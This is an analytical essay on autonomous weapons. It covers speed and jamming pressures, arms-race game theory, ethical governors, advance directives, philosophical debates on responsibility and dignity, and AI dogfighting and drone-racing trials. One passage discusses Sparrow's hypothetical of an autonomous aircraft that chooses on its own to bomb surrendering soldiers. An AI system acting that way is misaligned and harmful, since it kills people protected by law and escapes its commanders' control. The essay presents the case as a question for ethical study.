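An operator who controls a robot by radio can also lose the power to decide, at any speed, if the enemy jams the signal by drowning it out with noise. A tracked robot might be approaching a building at walking pace, leaving the operator several minutes to decide, but no amount of time is enough while jamming blocks the camera picture or the operator's reply.

Anderson and Waxman describe how weaknesses in the link between a person and a weapon could lead to autonomy. An enemy can jam or hack the link, so one technical response is to cut it deliberately, leaving the robot to depend on its own programming or become genuinely autonomous. They add that even a working link may be too slow to control a vehicle that has to manoeuvre very quickly.

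But jamming doesn't by itself force an army to let a robot choose targets. Designers can program a robot that loses contact to stop, return to where it last had a signal, carry on to a target that a person has already picked, or search for a target and attack whatever it finds. Only the last option makes it an autonomous weapon under the definition used here. The others have drawbacks. A robot that stops whenever it loses its signal, for instance, is easy to defeat. Engineers can also make the link harder to cut, such as by using a cable.

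Incoming missiles push defensive weapons towards autonomy because they give little warning, and those weapons mostly shoot at other machines. Jamming puts the same pressure mainly on robots that an army sends far away, usually to attack, and these may be looking for soldiers in a village. Jamming has little effect on a gun guarding a base, because its operator can sit next to it and control it by wire.

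### Does one side's automation force the other's?

The forecast that people will drop out of combat relies heavily on the argument that if one army automates, its rivals must automate too or lose. Heller (2023) describes a "frantic race" to develop autonomous weapons and lists speed, precise targeting and the protection of an army's own forces among the advantages that drive it.

The table shows the simplest form of the argument, with two sides, Blue and Red. The numbers are Blue's ranking of the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and Red's ranking is the mirror image.

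| | Red keeps people in the loop | Red automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue keeps people in the loop** | Both sides decide at human speed, and people can catch some mistakes. Blue: 3 | Red shoots first in fast exchanges. Blue: 1 |
| **Blue automates** | Blue shoots first in fast exchanges. Blue: 4 | Neither side is faster, and both risk errors that nobody has time to stop. Blue: 2 |

These rankings create a prisoner's dilemma. Blue should automate whether or not Red does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if Red keeps people in the loop, and 2 instead of 1 if Red automates. Red reasons the same way, so both end up with their third-best outcome, although they would have preferred that both keep people in the loop.

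This result depends on the assumed rankings, however. Red's automation gives Blue a reason to automate only if Blue would do better by following than by staying as it is. If two automated forces are so likely to start an accidental war that Blue ranks mutual automation last, Blue should keep people in the loop even after Red has automated, and accept some losses. If an automated force would shoot so many of its own aircraft that automating first is worse than mutual restraint, Blue would still follow Red but would have no reason to go first. An agreement could then hold, provided each side could check what the other was doing. Checking would be difficult, since a gun that needs human approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and an update could remove that requirement overnight.

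Blue's decision time also depends on what Red has automated. If Red's software picks targets for a missile that flies at 300 m/s, the missile flies no faster and Blue still has its 45 seconds. Red's automation puts pressure on Blue's timing if it makes the weapons harder to detect, lets more of them arrive at once, or lets them react to what Blue does.

A duel is the clearest example of the last of these. If two armed ground robots come round opposite corners and detect each other at the same moment, the one that fires first has a large advantage, so an operator who needs 10 seconds will usually lose to a machine that needs one. A gun crew facing a missile has a fixed deadline, but a robot in a duel has to be faster than its opponent. Competition over speed is therefore hardest to stop in duels, because a side that has cut its reaction time to one second still gains by cutting it to half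 a second.

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, compare such fights to unarmed combat between people, limiting the comparison to evenly matched opponents. The fighters first study each other, which takes some thought, and then exchange blows by reflex, because stopping to think would expose them to attack. The paper predicts that people will take part mainly in the first phase, and that the pace and complexity will eventually push them out of that one too. It treats fully automated systems that are always switched on as inevitable "barring regulation by treaty". The comparison is convincing for the exchange of blows, but less so for the earlier phase, when two forces may watch each other for weeks.

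Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a country is more likely to accept risky forms of automation if it fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. To such a country, staying slow while its enemy automates looks catastrophic, so it may automate too, even if it thinks the machines are unreliable. They also warn that fighting at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation, which would make it worse for everyone if both sides automated. But CNA found Chinese writers who expect AI to increase the advantage of moving first, and a government that believes this has more reason to automate before its rival does.

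A military that has to respond to an enemy's autonomous weapon doesn't always have to copy it. Anderson and Waxman imagine a country selling an autonomous weapon that attacks anyone firing a gun in a city and can't take account of civilians. They point out that such a weapon is much easier to build than a lawful one. American commanders who met it in battle couldn't lawfully deploy the same thing, but they might want faster and more autonomous defences against it. Those defences would target the weapon rather than people. The Americans would still be automating more than they had planned, but they would leave far fewer choices about harming people to software than if they had copied the weapon.

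### Deciding earlier

One reply to the argument is that a person can decide in advance, perhaps the day before. Warships with Aegis, an American air-defence system, partly work this way. Feldman and colleagues report that a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the coming mission before each deployment. The board prepares packages of settings for semi-automatic and fully automatic behaviour, which the captain can activate later. If a missile appears, the computer may fire without human approval at that moment, but people have already decided what it should fire at.

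An order given beforehand answers the argument from speed well if the crew already knows everything that matters, as it may on an empty sea. Such an order also works against a swarm and after the loss of a radio link. In these cases, a machine must carry out the decision because time is short, but a person can still make it.

The reply fails if the scene changes too late for a person to act, for instance if a family walks out of a cellar into the line of fire. The earlier order can forbid shooting when there is a person behind the target, but the machine still has to judge on the spot whether someone is there, or else fire without making that judgment.

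Anderson and Waxman mention a compromise in which a robot fires by itself but requests higher approval when it estimates that harm to bystanders will exceed a certain level. If only 5 seconds are available and a commander needs 10 to decide, requesting approval amounts to holding fire. That may well be the right default when civilians are at risk, and a person can choose it beforehand. But the robot still has to estimate the harm, and if its estimate is too low, it will fire without requesting approval.

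### Buying time with better sensors

The other inputs to the formula aren't fixed either. Rearranging it gives the detection distance at which a person who needs h seconds has just enough time:

D = R + v × (w + h)

For the faster missile, this comes to 2,000 + 900 × 25 = 24,500 metres, so an extra 4.5 kilometres of warning would give an operator who needs ten seconds time to decide. For the FPV drone, it is 60 + 30 × 13 = 450 metres instead of 300. Defenders might detect the drone at that distance by placing microphones or small radars further forward. A faster interceptor also helps, since the operator can use every second it saves to decide.

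Physical limits restrict how early defenders can detect an attack. A radar 20 metres above the sea can see a missile flying at 5 metres only within about 28 kilometres, because of the curve of the Earth. On land, trees and houses can hide a drone until it is very close, even from a better sensor on the same mast. Defenders can put the sensor on an aircraft, but attackers can build a faster missile. This contest has no obvious end, so an army that relies on early warning today can't be sure of having it in ten years.

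Defenders can also reduce the time a person needs. If software sorts the radar tracks, marks the airliners and presents one clear question, an operator might need 4 seconds instead of 10, and the 5 seconds available would be enough. Horowitz and colleagues similarly argue that in nuclear crises, properly used automation can give leaders more time by processing information faster. Automating the detect and identify steps can therefore keep a person in the decide step. But it also increases the risk of automation bias, since an operator with 4 seconds has little time to do more than agree with the software.

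### Attackers can usually wait

The formula describes a defender with something flying towards it, which is not the situation in most attacks on people. A parked truck or a squad asleep in a barn has a closing speed of zero, so dividing distance by speed gives no deadline. An operator can watch the barn for an hour, ask a colleague, and check whether a family lives there. The argument from speed therefore provides almost no support for letting a machine decide to attack such targets.

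Some targets, such as a rocket launcher that fires and drives away, may be gone within minutes, and attackers who hesitate will miss them. A person who needs 10 seconds to decide still has enough time. Commanders also have to consider that a launcher they miss could fire again at somebody else, but this is an ordinary choice between risks, which a person has time to think through.

The difference between attack and defence is less clear once an attacking robot meets resistance. Its operator may choose when to send it, but once the defenders fire, it may have to shoot at an incoming interceptor within a second or two. It would be sensible to let the robot do that by itself while leaving the attack on the barn to a person. However, one machine often has both jobs. Anderson and Waxman observe that fighter aircraft attack targets on the ground as well as in the air, so automation introduced for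 air combat may spread to weapons aimed at the ground. Software that is allowed to fire freely at missiles needs a separate rule for when the pilotless aircraft turns from a dogfight to a column of trucks, which might be carrying ammunition or refugees.

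## Arguments about which ethical choices a machine may carry out

When a person is too slow to approve each shot, a machine has to fire without approval or not fire at all. But people may still make most of the moral choice in advance, for example by setting a gun to fire at anything faster than 200 m/s in a certain sector. The gun would be making the choice itself if it weighed the lives of people under the falling wreckage against the lives of the soldiers behind the gun.

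Lin and colleagues distinguish between operational and functional morality. A robot is *operationally moral* if its designers can foresee every option it will face and program a suitable response to each. It doesn't evaluate consequences or rank conflicting rules, so the designers and the people who deploy it make all the moral choices. A *functionally moral* robot can assess moral considerations itself and respond to them.

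They expected that operational morality would not be enough for many military robots, because engineers can't foresee everything a complex machine will encounter or how it will react. Operational morality is probably enough for a gun on a ship in an empty ocean, but a ground robot in a town might encounter a looter with a rifle and a soldier carrying a wounded child on the same street.

How much of a moral choice a robot makes depends on how much its instructions leave open. A programmer who writes "hold fire if anyone is within 20 metres" has made a moral choice that the robot then applies, while one who writes "hold fire if the harm would be excessive" has left most of the choice to the robot.

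### Checking each shot against rules

The best-known design for building such rules into a weapon is the *ethical governor* of the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, presented a prototype that was meant to keep a robot's lethal actions within the laws of war and its rules of engagement. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the order of its checks, which run roughly as follows (the examples are illustrative):

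1. Proposed action. The robot's planning software proposes to attack something, and the governor intercepts the proposal because it involves lethal force.
2. Evidence. The governor gathers what the robot knows about the scene and puts it in logical form, such as "the target is a vehicle" and "the vehicle is armed".
3. Prohibitions. If the attack would break a ban, such as one on firing at hospitals, the governor vetoes it.
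4. Obligations. The governor also vetoes the attack if the robot hasn't met a requirement, such as confirming the target with a second sensor.
5. Estimate of civilian harm. If the attack has passed so far, the governor looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to stop the target with the least harm to others.
6. Permission or veto. The robot may then fire. Whenever the governor intervenes, it notifies the planning software, which can try another plan, and warns the operator of a possible violation.

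The governor checks the actions that the planning software proposes, and it can only restrain the robot. If the software overlooks a threat to a squad and proposes no response, the governor cannot initiate one.

The governor also relies on the evidence step being right, because a ban on attacking civilians does not protect a civilian whom the software has labelled a fighter. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) questions how this step can be made reliable when fighters may wear no uniform and even people struggle to tell them from civilians. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises the same problem in *Robots and respect* (2016), noting that men in many conflict zones carry weapons as a matter of honour, and that old tanks sometimes stand in playgrounds for children to climb on.

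*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) notes that governors are also limited to judging single actions or short plans. A robot could make fifty attacks near the same village, each with an acceptably small risk to the residents, and pass the check every time even though the total risk was large. The paper proposes a running score of how far the robot's behaviour has strayed from what is acceptable.

Arkin told Hyman, a science writer, that he didn't know whether the Pentagon would ever use his design.

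### Signing the decision beforehand

The governor does not determine who chooses the rules for a particular mission, or how carefully. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write these rules in an *advance control directive*, a signed document that sets out what an autonomous system may do while people can't intervene. Devitt took the idea from medicine, where patients write advance care directives about the treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

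The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down a fast weapon so that people could think through each of its decisions. The directive would cover the machine's capabilities and weaknesses, the conditions it needs, the missions it may perform, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover what the machine must not do, since Devitt holds commanders responsible for failures to act as well as for actions.

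A patient's directive carries less weight if the patient had poor information or only one hurried conversation with a doctor, and Devitt applies the same test to officers. A commander whose staff gave her only part of the facts hasn't really made the decision, even if she signed off on it.

The medical comparison is also evidence against the proposal. Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a poor record, because real illnesses rarely follow the course that patients imagined. A battle is at least as unpredictable, and the enemy tries to make the plan fail. Devitt replies that machines can have much narrower tasks than doctors, so planning for some of their functions may be possible. That is plausible for a torpedo sent to disable one ship, one of Devitt's less controversial examples, but much less plausible for a robot that patrols a town for a week.

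Devitt argues that if a particular use of autonomous weapons is justified, it ought to have a directive, but doesn't claim that such weapons are justified. Devitt later told a Red Cross conference that they can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours, and gave close-in guns as an example. These remarks were published under the name Conroy in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024).

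### Refusing to reconsider

A directive commits a commander to a decision before she sees the scene. The philosopher MacIntosh (2014) argues in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation...* that it can be right to give up the last chance to change one's mind before a weapon kills, though many people think somebody should always have that chance. MacIntosh assumes a well-meaning commander who has already considered whether the weapon is likely to spare civilians and avoid excessive harm.

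In his planning case, the commander thinks most clearly before the attack and expects confusion or temptation to distort her judgment later. In another case, the weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy believes nobody will call it off. Recall may also be impossible, as with a bullet, or dangerous, because the enemy could hack a robot through the radio link that lets a commander stop it. A weapon that pauses for approval may be too slow to hit the right people and spare the others.

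The planning case has the usual weakness of advance decisions, since circumstances can change afterwards. MacIntosh accepts that the commander must reconsider if she learns that many more people will die than she predicted, but holds that pity she foresaw is no reason to stop.

He also answers the objection that automation would keep people from learning what killing means by facing it. He says they can learn afterwards by interviewing witnesses and studying film. This may improve later attacks, but it comes too late for anyone the commander would have spared in the attack being studied.

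MacIntosh would let a robot call off its own attack if it could detect that the moral situation had changed, because he cares more about whether the result is right than about whether a person or a machine reconsiders the decision. Such a robot would need some functional morality, even though the commander had made the original decision.

### A surrendering soldier beside an enemy robot

Suppose an enemy ground robot turns its machine gun towards a squad in an open field. An enemy soldier two metres from the robot drops his rifle and raises his hands. The squad's own robot has a machine gun and a grenade launcher. It must fire within three seconds to save the squad, but its operator needs ten.

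Arkin's governor intercepts a proposal to fire a grenade at the enemy robot. The surrendering soldier is hors de combat, so nobody may target him, but the grenade is aimed at the robot. If the programmers wrote the ban to cover only targets, the governor would allow the shot. The harm estimate may allow it too, because the treaty's rule on proportionality mentions civilians, and a surrendering soldier isn't a civilian. If a programmer copied that wording literally, the estimate would count the soldier's death as zero.

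If the ban instead covers anyone within the blast, the governor vetoes the grenade before looking for a safer weapon. The planning software then has the rest of the three seconds to propose an alternative, such as a short burst at the enemy robot's gun. The best version would count the soldier in the harm estimate and choose the burst immediately.

Under Devitt's proposal, the result depends on whether somebody raised this possibility during the simulations. If so, the directive might limit the robot to bullets when a surrendering person is within ten metres of the target. If not, the robot might match the scene to the nearest one in the directive, an enemy robot with an enemy soldier beside it, where the soldier is a lawful target and the grenade is the obvious choice.

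On MacIntosh's view, the commander may let the robot fire if she had already considered a surrender like this and judged that saving the squad justified the risk to the soldier. If she hadn't, his raised hands are a new fact, and the decision should be reconsidered. She can't reconsider it in three seconds, so the robot has to do it.

All three approaches can therefore lead to the burst at the gun, provided the robot recognises the surrender. If it misidentifies a man raising his hands as one lifting a rocket launcher, none of the approaches protects him. Sparrow considers white flags and electronic "surrender beacons", which might help soldiers who want to surrender, as some in Ukraine have done in front of robots. They don't help an unconscious soldier, who may look much like one lying in ambush when viewed through a sensor.

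### When automation would reduce expected deaths

The squad would probably want their robot to fire even if it made more mistakes than a person. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when that preference would save lives overall.

Suppose the machine wrongly kills 0.02 people per engagement, or 20 in a thousand engagements. A human operator wrongly kills 0.01, but responds too late 30% of the time. Let L be the average number of lives that each late response costs. The expected deaths per engagement are:

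machine: 0.02

human: 0.01 + 0.3 × L

The machine causes fewer deaths if

L > (0.02 − 0.01) / 0.3 ≈ 0.033,

which is one life for every thirty late responses.

| What a late response costs | Deaths per 1,000 engagements, human | Deaths per 1,000 engagements, machine |
|---|---|---|
| Only a robot | 10 | 20 |
| One life in 30 late responses | 20 | 20 |
| One life in 10 late responses | 40 | 20 |
| One life every time | 310 | 20 |

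The same gun could therefore need human approval to fire while it guards a parked supply robot, but fire automatically while it guards a squad. A commander can choose the setting beforehand. For most attacks on people who aren't an immediate threat, a delay does little harm, so it's better for a human to decide.

This simplified calculation assumes that the machine is never late and always stops the threat. It also assumes that 0.01 is the operator's average over all engagements, including the late ones. If 0.01 applied only to the 70% of engagements in which the operator responds in time, the threshold would rise to about 0.043.

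The error rates are also hard to know. Devitt describes a ground robot whose software assigns 95% confidence to its identification of an enemy truck. That figure is meaningful only if conditions resemble those the software was trained in. In fog, or if the enemy has put out cardboard wheels as decoys, the true accuracy could be far lower. Copies of a program also share its faults, so a thousand robots could make the same mistake at once.

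MacIntosh argues that losing an expensive machine will probably lead to deaths later, because it can no longer protect anyone, so "only a robot" may not be accurate either. If each lost robot led to 0.04 further deaths, the machine would do better even in the first row of the table. The argument is more convincing for a scarce air-defence vehicle than for a cheap drone that a factory can replace within days.

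Finally, an army has more than these two options. Earlier warning would reduce the 30%. A gun could also fire by itself only when it detects nobody near the target, and otherwise leave the decision to a person.

### Are the deaths interchangeable?

The calculation treats the wrongful death of a civilian and the death of a defended soldier as equal. If every late response results in one death, fewer people would die overall with the machine even if it wrongly killed 0.3 people per engagement, thirty times as many as the human. An army could use this reasoning to justify protecting its soldiers by putting the people around them at greater risk.

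One remedy is to give wrongful deaths more weight. If each counts ten times as much as a soldier's death, the threshold rises from 0.033 to 0.33. Anyone who thinks that saving any number of soldiers can't justify an extra wrongful death would choose the human whenever the human kills fewer people wrongfully. Choosing the weight is a moral judgment that somebody has to make before the robot is switched on.

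Sparrow objects to judging robots by whether they behave better than human soldiers, the standard that Arkin and Lin and colleagues share. He argues that the standard should be never to kill innocent people deliberately or negligently. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. We can reasonably demand perfect conduct from soldiers even though they seldom achieve it, but a commander who deploys an error-prone machine knows that it won't meet that standard.

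This is a good reason not to treat an error rate as permission to make that many errors, but a weaker reason to prefer people to machines. A commander who sends exhausted nineteen-year-old soldiers to a checkpoint also knows that some of them will shoot the wrong person. If a machine would kill fewer civilians at the checkpoint, the civilians who pass through it have a strong complaint against a commander who refuses to use it.

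Some defenders of drones appeal to what civilians want. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were more destructive. Sparrow doesn't think this amounts to consent, because they were choosing between two threats that others had imposed on them. He accepts that the preference may be rational, but that would show only that the drones would do less harm, not that either operation was justified.

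### Can a machine judge proportionality?

Judging proportionality requires estimating the military gain as well as counting deaths. Sparrow says the gain depends on what destroying the target would achieve, whether there are other ways to achieve it, what happens if the attackers wait, and whether they will get another chance. In 2016 he thought a computer would need human-level general intelligence to judge such things. Software has since become much better at interpreting scenes and reasoning about them, so his claim about what computers can't do is now weaker. But a small robot at the front may still lack relevant information, such as why its commander wants a bridge destroyed or that another unit took the far bank ten minutes ago.

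The law doesn't give a machine a formula for deciding what is proportionate, and two reasonable commanders could disagree about it. Devitt notes that commanders have to judge proportionality for themselves, and that courts ask what a "reasonable military commander" would have done.

MacIntosh argues that this vagueness favors machines. If the law allows a range of answers, a machine only has to give one within that range, and "good enough is all that law ever is". This argument works for cases in the middle of the range, but near the edge the machine would have to identify where the range ends, which is the difficult part.

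A commander can also set the military gain beforehand and leave the machine to estimate only the harm. This suits defence better than attack. The value of stopping a missile about to hit a squad is the lives of the squad, which is easy to state the day before, but the value of destroying a bridge can disappear while the drone is on its way.

Sparrow accepts that machines might distinguish targets reliably, and perhaps better than people, in limited kinds of combat, such as fighting between submarines or aircraft, where there are few civilians and military equipment is distinctive. But he doesn't think restricting machines to these kinds of combat makes it much easier for them to recognise who is hors de combat, and the problem extends to equipment. A ship whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat is no longer a threat, but it can look the same on radar as one that is.

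Sparrow argues that a robot can't be trusted to refer hard cases to a person, because recognising a hard case takes as much moral judgment as resolving it. This is too strong for simple triggers. A robot needs no moral judgment to refer a decision whenever it detects a human shape within 20 metres of a target, though it will do so too often and may miss someone behind a wall.

### Who answers for a mistake?

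In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has its own reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he asks who that could be in this case.

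The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, and they couldn't predict what it would learn later. The commander accepted a risk by launching it, as an artillery officer does with shells that may land off target. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame her for its choices. The machine can't be responsible either, because punishing it would require it to suffer in a way we could take seriously. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but can't bear the blame themselves.

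Sparrow's argument applies best to the machine in his example, which has something like beliefs and desires of its own. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were more like other long-range weapons, and in his 2016 paper he concedes that the argument depends on a demanding idea of autonomy. If a gun's software fires at anything moving faster than a set speed, the officer who set the speed is an obvious person to question.

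Advance decisions partly address this problem. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) designed software to advise people on their responsibility before a mission begins, and under Devitt's directive a commander signs the decision. A commander who signs knowing that the machine wrongly kills 20 people in a thousand engagements has accepted that risk and can be asked to justify it.

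But if the true figure turns out to be 200 because of a fault that no test revealed, it is harder to hold anyone responsible, since by Devitt's own criteria people aren't morally responsible for what they couldn't have foreseen. Armies already face this problem with defective ammunition, and they can investigate the maker and the testers. But if software keeps learning after the tests, an investigation may find that everyone did their job properly.

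Keeping a person in the loop doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who fires at an icon that a computer has labelled hostile. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame, even though he pressed the button.

### Is it disrespectful to let a machine kill?

Sparrow objects that even a machine that always chose the right target might wrong the people it killed. The objection draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that fighters must still treat their enemies as persons. A soldier who decides that someone is a combatant and shoots him has at least considered him, but it seems that no person has considered the target when a machine makes the decision.

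Sparrow sees a problem with this version of the argument. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship is between the enemy and the officer who launched it. She may not know whom she is killing, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. Sparrow therefore relies on convention. Mutilating a corpse is wrong because of the contempt it expresses, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on what people think. He takes public hostility to killer robots as a sign that most people think that to be killed by one is to be treated like vermin, and he thinks this is enough to support a ban.

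MacIntosh asks what the people involved would choose. He expects you would switch on an automatic sentry gun if it were the only defence against a murderous army about to overrun your village. He also suggests that a machine might be easier to face than a person who could show pity but refuses to. His examples show that more urgent needs can outweigh respect, but not that respect is unimportant, and he accepts that it may sometimes be wise to respect an enemy's own idea of a dignified death.

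An argument from convention holds only as long as the convention does. It is also weak when applied to a gun that shoots at missiles or robots, because the gun doesn't target people. MacIntosh thinks robots might be allowed to fight each other even if it were wrong for them to fight people. The argument is strongest when a machine selects people to attack, and in most of those attacks a person has time to decide.

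### The halting problem

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that there is a mathematical limit to how ethical any machine can be. They start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. No program can do this correctly in every case. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

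In one thought experiment, a robot guards an engineer suspected of sabotage. She has written the software for a railway switch, and men are working on a closed track. The robot may read all of her code. It should release her if the code is safe and hold her if any input could ever send a train onto the closed track. One choice is clearly right, but no program can determine which one for every possible piece of code.

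To prove this, they hide an arbitrary program, B, inside the switch software. When the software receives an input of length n, it runs B for n steps and performs the dangerous action only if B has stopped by then. Some input therefore triggers the dangerous action if and only if B eventually stops. A guard that could always tell whether such software is dangerous would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. In their military version, drones inspect the autopilots of self-driving convoys and must attack only the convoys with malicious software.

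The proof is sound, but few weapons have to judge every program that anyone could write. A gun that defends a squad has a fixed program, limited memory and a deadline. If its firing rule depends on ten yes-or-no facts, engineers can check all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Englert and colleagues note that their result concerns worst cases, which might be rare and artificial, and they don't claim that a human guard would do better.

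Designers can also make a bounded machine hold fire by default when it can't establish in time that a shot is permissible. The machine will then sometimes fail to save people, but its designers have chosen that mistake over firing an impermissible shot.

Engineers can also write software so that its safety can be proved, instead of trying to analyse arbitrary code. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) reports formal checks on a simple robot that might have to fall into a hole to protect a person. One property checked was that the robot chose an action that put it in the hole only if every alternative also put it there or led to the person falling in or colliding with something. Englert and colleagues would prefer that nobody build lethal autonomous weapons, but they recommend requiring a computer-checkable proof that such a system's software meets its specification.

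Engineers can prove that a gun will never fire when its software reports a person within five metres, but they can't prove in the same way that the software will detect every person. It might miss a man in a muddy uniform, half hidden by a robot, with his hands in the air.

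## Experiments on people and machines deciding under time pressure

The timing examples used an assumed human decision time of 10 seconds, and the comparison of wrongful deaths used invented error rates. Experiments can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. The best known are contests of speed between a machine and a human pilot. In other trials, one person is in charge of many robots, or software is compared with staff officers at making battle plans. Psychologists have also measured how well people judge when they are hurried or given a computer's advice.

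### Dogfights in simulation and in the air

In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials. AI programs fought each other in simulated F-16 fighter jets, and the winner, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger in all five fights. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called the program's aiming "superhuman", according to Aviation Today (2020).

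He also pointed out that the program had perfect information about both aircraft, a major difference from real combat. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) adds that the organisers could only partly simulate that information for Banger. A pilot in a real dogfight can lose sight of the enemy or misjudge his speed. The program didn't have to detect its opponent, and it didn't have to identify it because the only other aircraft was the enemy. The trial therefore tested only how well software manoeuvres and shoots when it is given complete information about both aircraft.

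Five fights against one pilot is also a small sample. A program with a 55% chance of winning each fight would win all five about one time in twenty.

DARPA then moved the software into a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. The first flights had a safety pilot on board and used simulated enemies and weapons (DARPA, 2023). The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (DARPA, 2024) describes these flights as the first in which AI flew an F-16 against a crewed one at dogfighting range. DARPA says such manoeuvres continued in 2024.

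AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* notes that the Air Force wouldn't say who won. Hefron told reporters that the programme was mainly about "building trust in responsible AI" rather than dogfighting, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). So the flights are good evidence that software can safely fly a fast jet close to another one, but they tell us almost nothing about whether it outfights a pilot.

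The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights in the programme, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Devitt wants commanders to rehearse a machine's decisions in simulation before they sign an advance directive. If engineers change the software that often, a commander may have rehearsed with a different version from the one she deploys.

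### Drone races

Drone racing has better public numbers. Human pilots wear goggles and steer small first-person-view (FPV) drones through a series of gates. In 2022, the University of Zurich's Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level pilots, on an indoor track.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that raced in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, in a competition organised by others. The drone had one camera and a motion sensor, with no outside system tracking its position. One neural network picked out the gates in the camera image. Another, trained by trial and error in simulation, sent commands to the motors 500 times a second. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the drone knocked out three human world champions in a row and that the results appeared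 in *Science Robotics* in October 2026.

The heat-by-heat results are less one-sided than the headline. None of the three champions recorded a finishing time in his heat against the Delft drone, and the drone didn't record one in the final either. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, faster than the 19.71 to 24.07 seconds that two of those pilots took in other heats. But two other teams' AI drones failed to record a time in their quarter-finals and lost to people who flew slowly and finished.

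The Delft team could make its drone more reliable by flying it more slowly. Its most reliable controller took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88% of 43 flights. The one that won the time trial took about 17 seconds and succeeded in 5 of 7 flights. The team chose its fastest controller for the semi-final and final, which is sensible in a race, where a crash means losing a drone. An army choosing a setting for an interceptor drone above a village would face the same choice, but a crash there could hurt people on the ground.

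At the next Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026, however, the world champion MinChan Kim beat an AI drone by five races to four after the drone hit a gate in the deciding race, according to the organiser's press release, published by City AM as *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). *On Your Own* (2026) describes another drone that matches professional pilots without external tracking. The best autonomous drones and the best human pilots currently seem to be about equal on a marked course when the drone uses a camera like the pilot's.

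Drones with better information have done better. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced Zurich drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. A motion-capture system tracked the drones, and the software also received the relative position and velocity of every competitor. In solo time trials, the software's best time was 16.1 seconds and Schaepper's was 17.1, and neither crashed.

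Schaepper did much worse when he raced against opponents. In five one-on-one races he covered an average of 53% of the course before crashing, while the software finished every time. In four races against three drones, he averaged 58% and they averaged 92%. He was usually behind, and he tried riskier and riskier moves to catch up. This is direct evidence that competition can impair a skilled person's judgment, though it comes from one man in nine races.

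| Trial | Result against people | What the software had that a fighter in war would usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Won 5–0 | Exact information about both aircraft |
| X-62A, 2023 | Not published | A known opponent |
| Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | Knocked out three champions | A map of the gates |
| Abu Dhabi, January 2026 | Lost 4–5 | A marked course |
| Zurich, 2026 | Ahead in nearly every race | External tracking, and every rival's position and velocity |

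The Delft drone beat a world champion at flying but couldn't detect other drones, which it would have to do in a fight. This limitation didn't matter against the human pilots, but in a race between four AI drones it flew into one of the others.

Geles and colleagues also found that drones can race poorly against drones they have not trained with. This matters for swarms because a military's drones will not have trained with the enemy's. The researchers first trained drones to fly the course as fast as possible, ignoring other drones. When four copies of one raced each other in simulation, they all took the same line and had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. Drones that had trained together avoided each other almost perfectly, but only because they had adapted to each other's behaviour. When each raced copies of itself, they completed only about 60% of the course. Training against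 a varied set of opponents worked best, with about 90% completion among four drones, though this fell to 56% among eight.

In all of these contests, somebody had already decided what the machine should do, so they measure only the speed of flying and, in the dogfights, of aiming. Human pilots are now at best as fast as machines at those tasks and often slower, which supports letting a machine steer an interceptor for the last few seconds. The contests don't test the separate decision of whether the interceptor should be chasing its target at all.

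### Soldiers who keep interrupting the swarm

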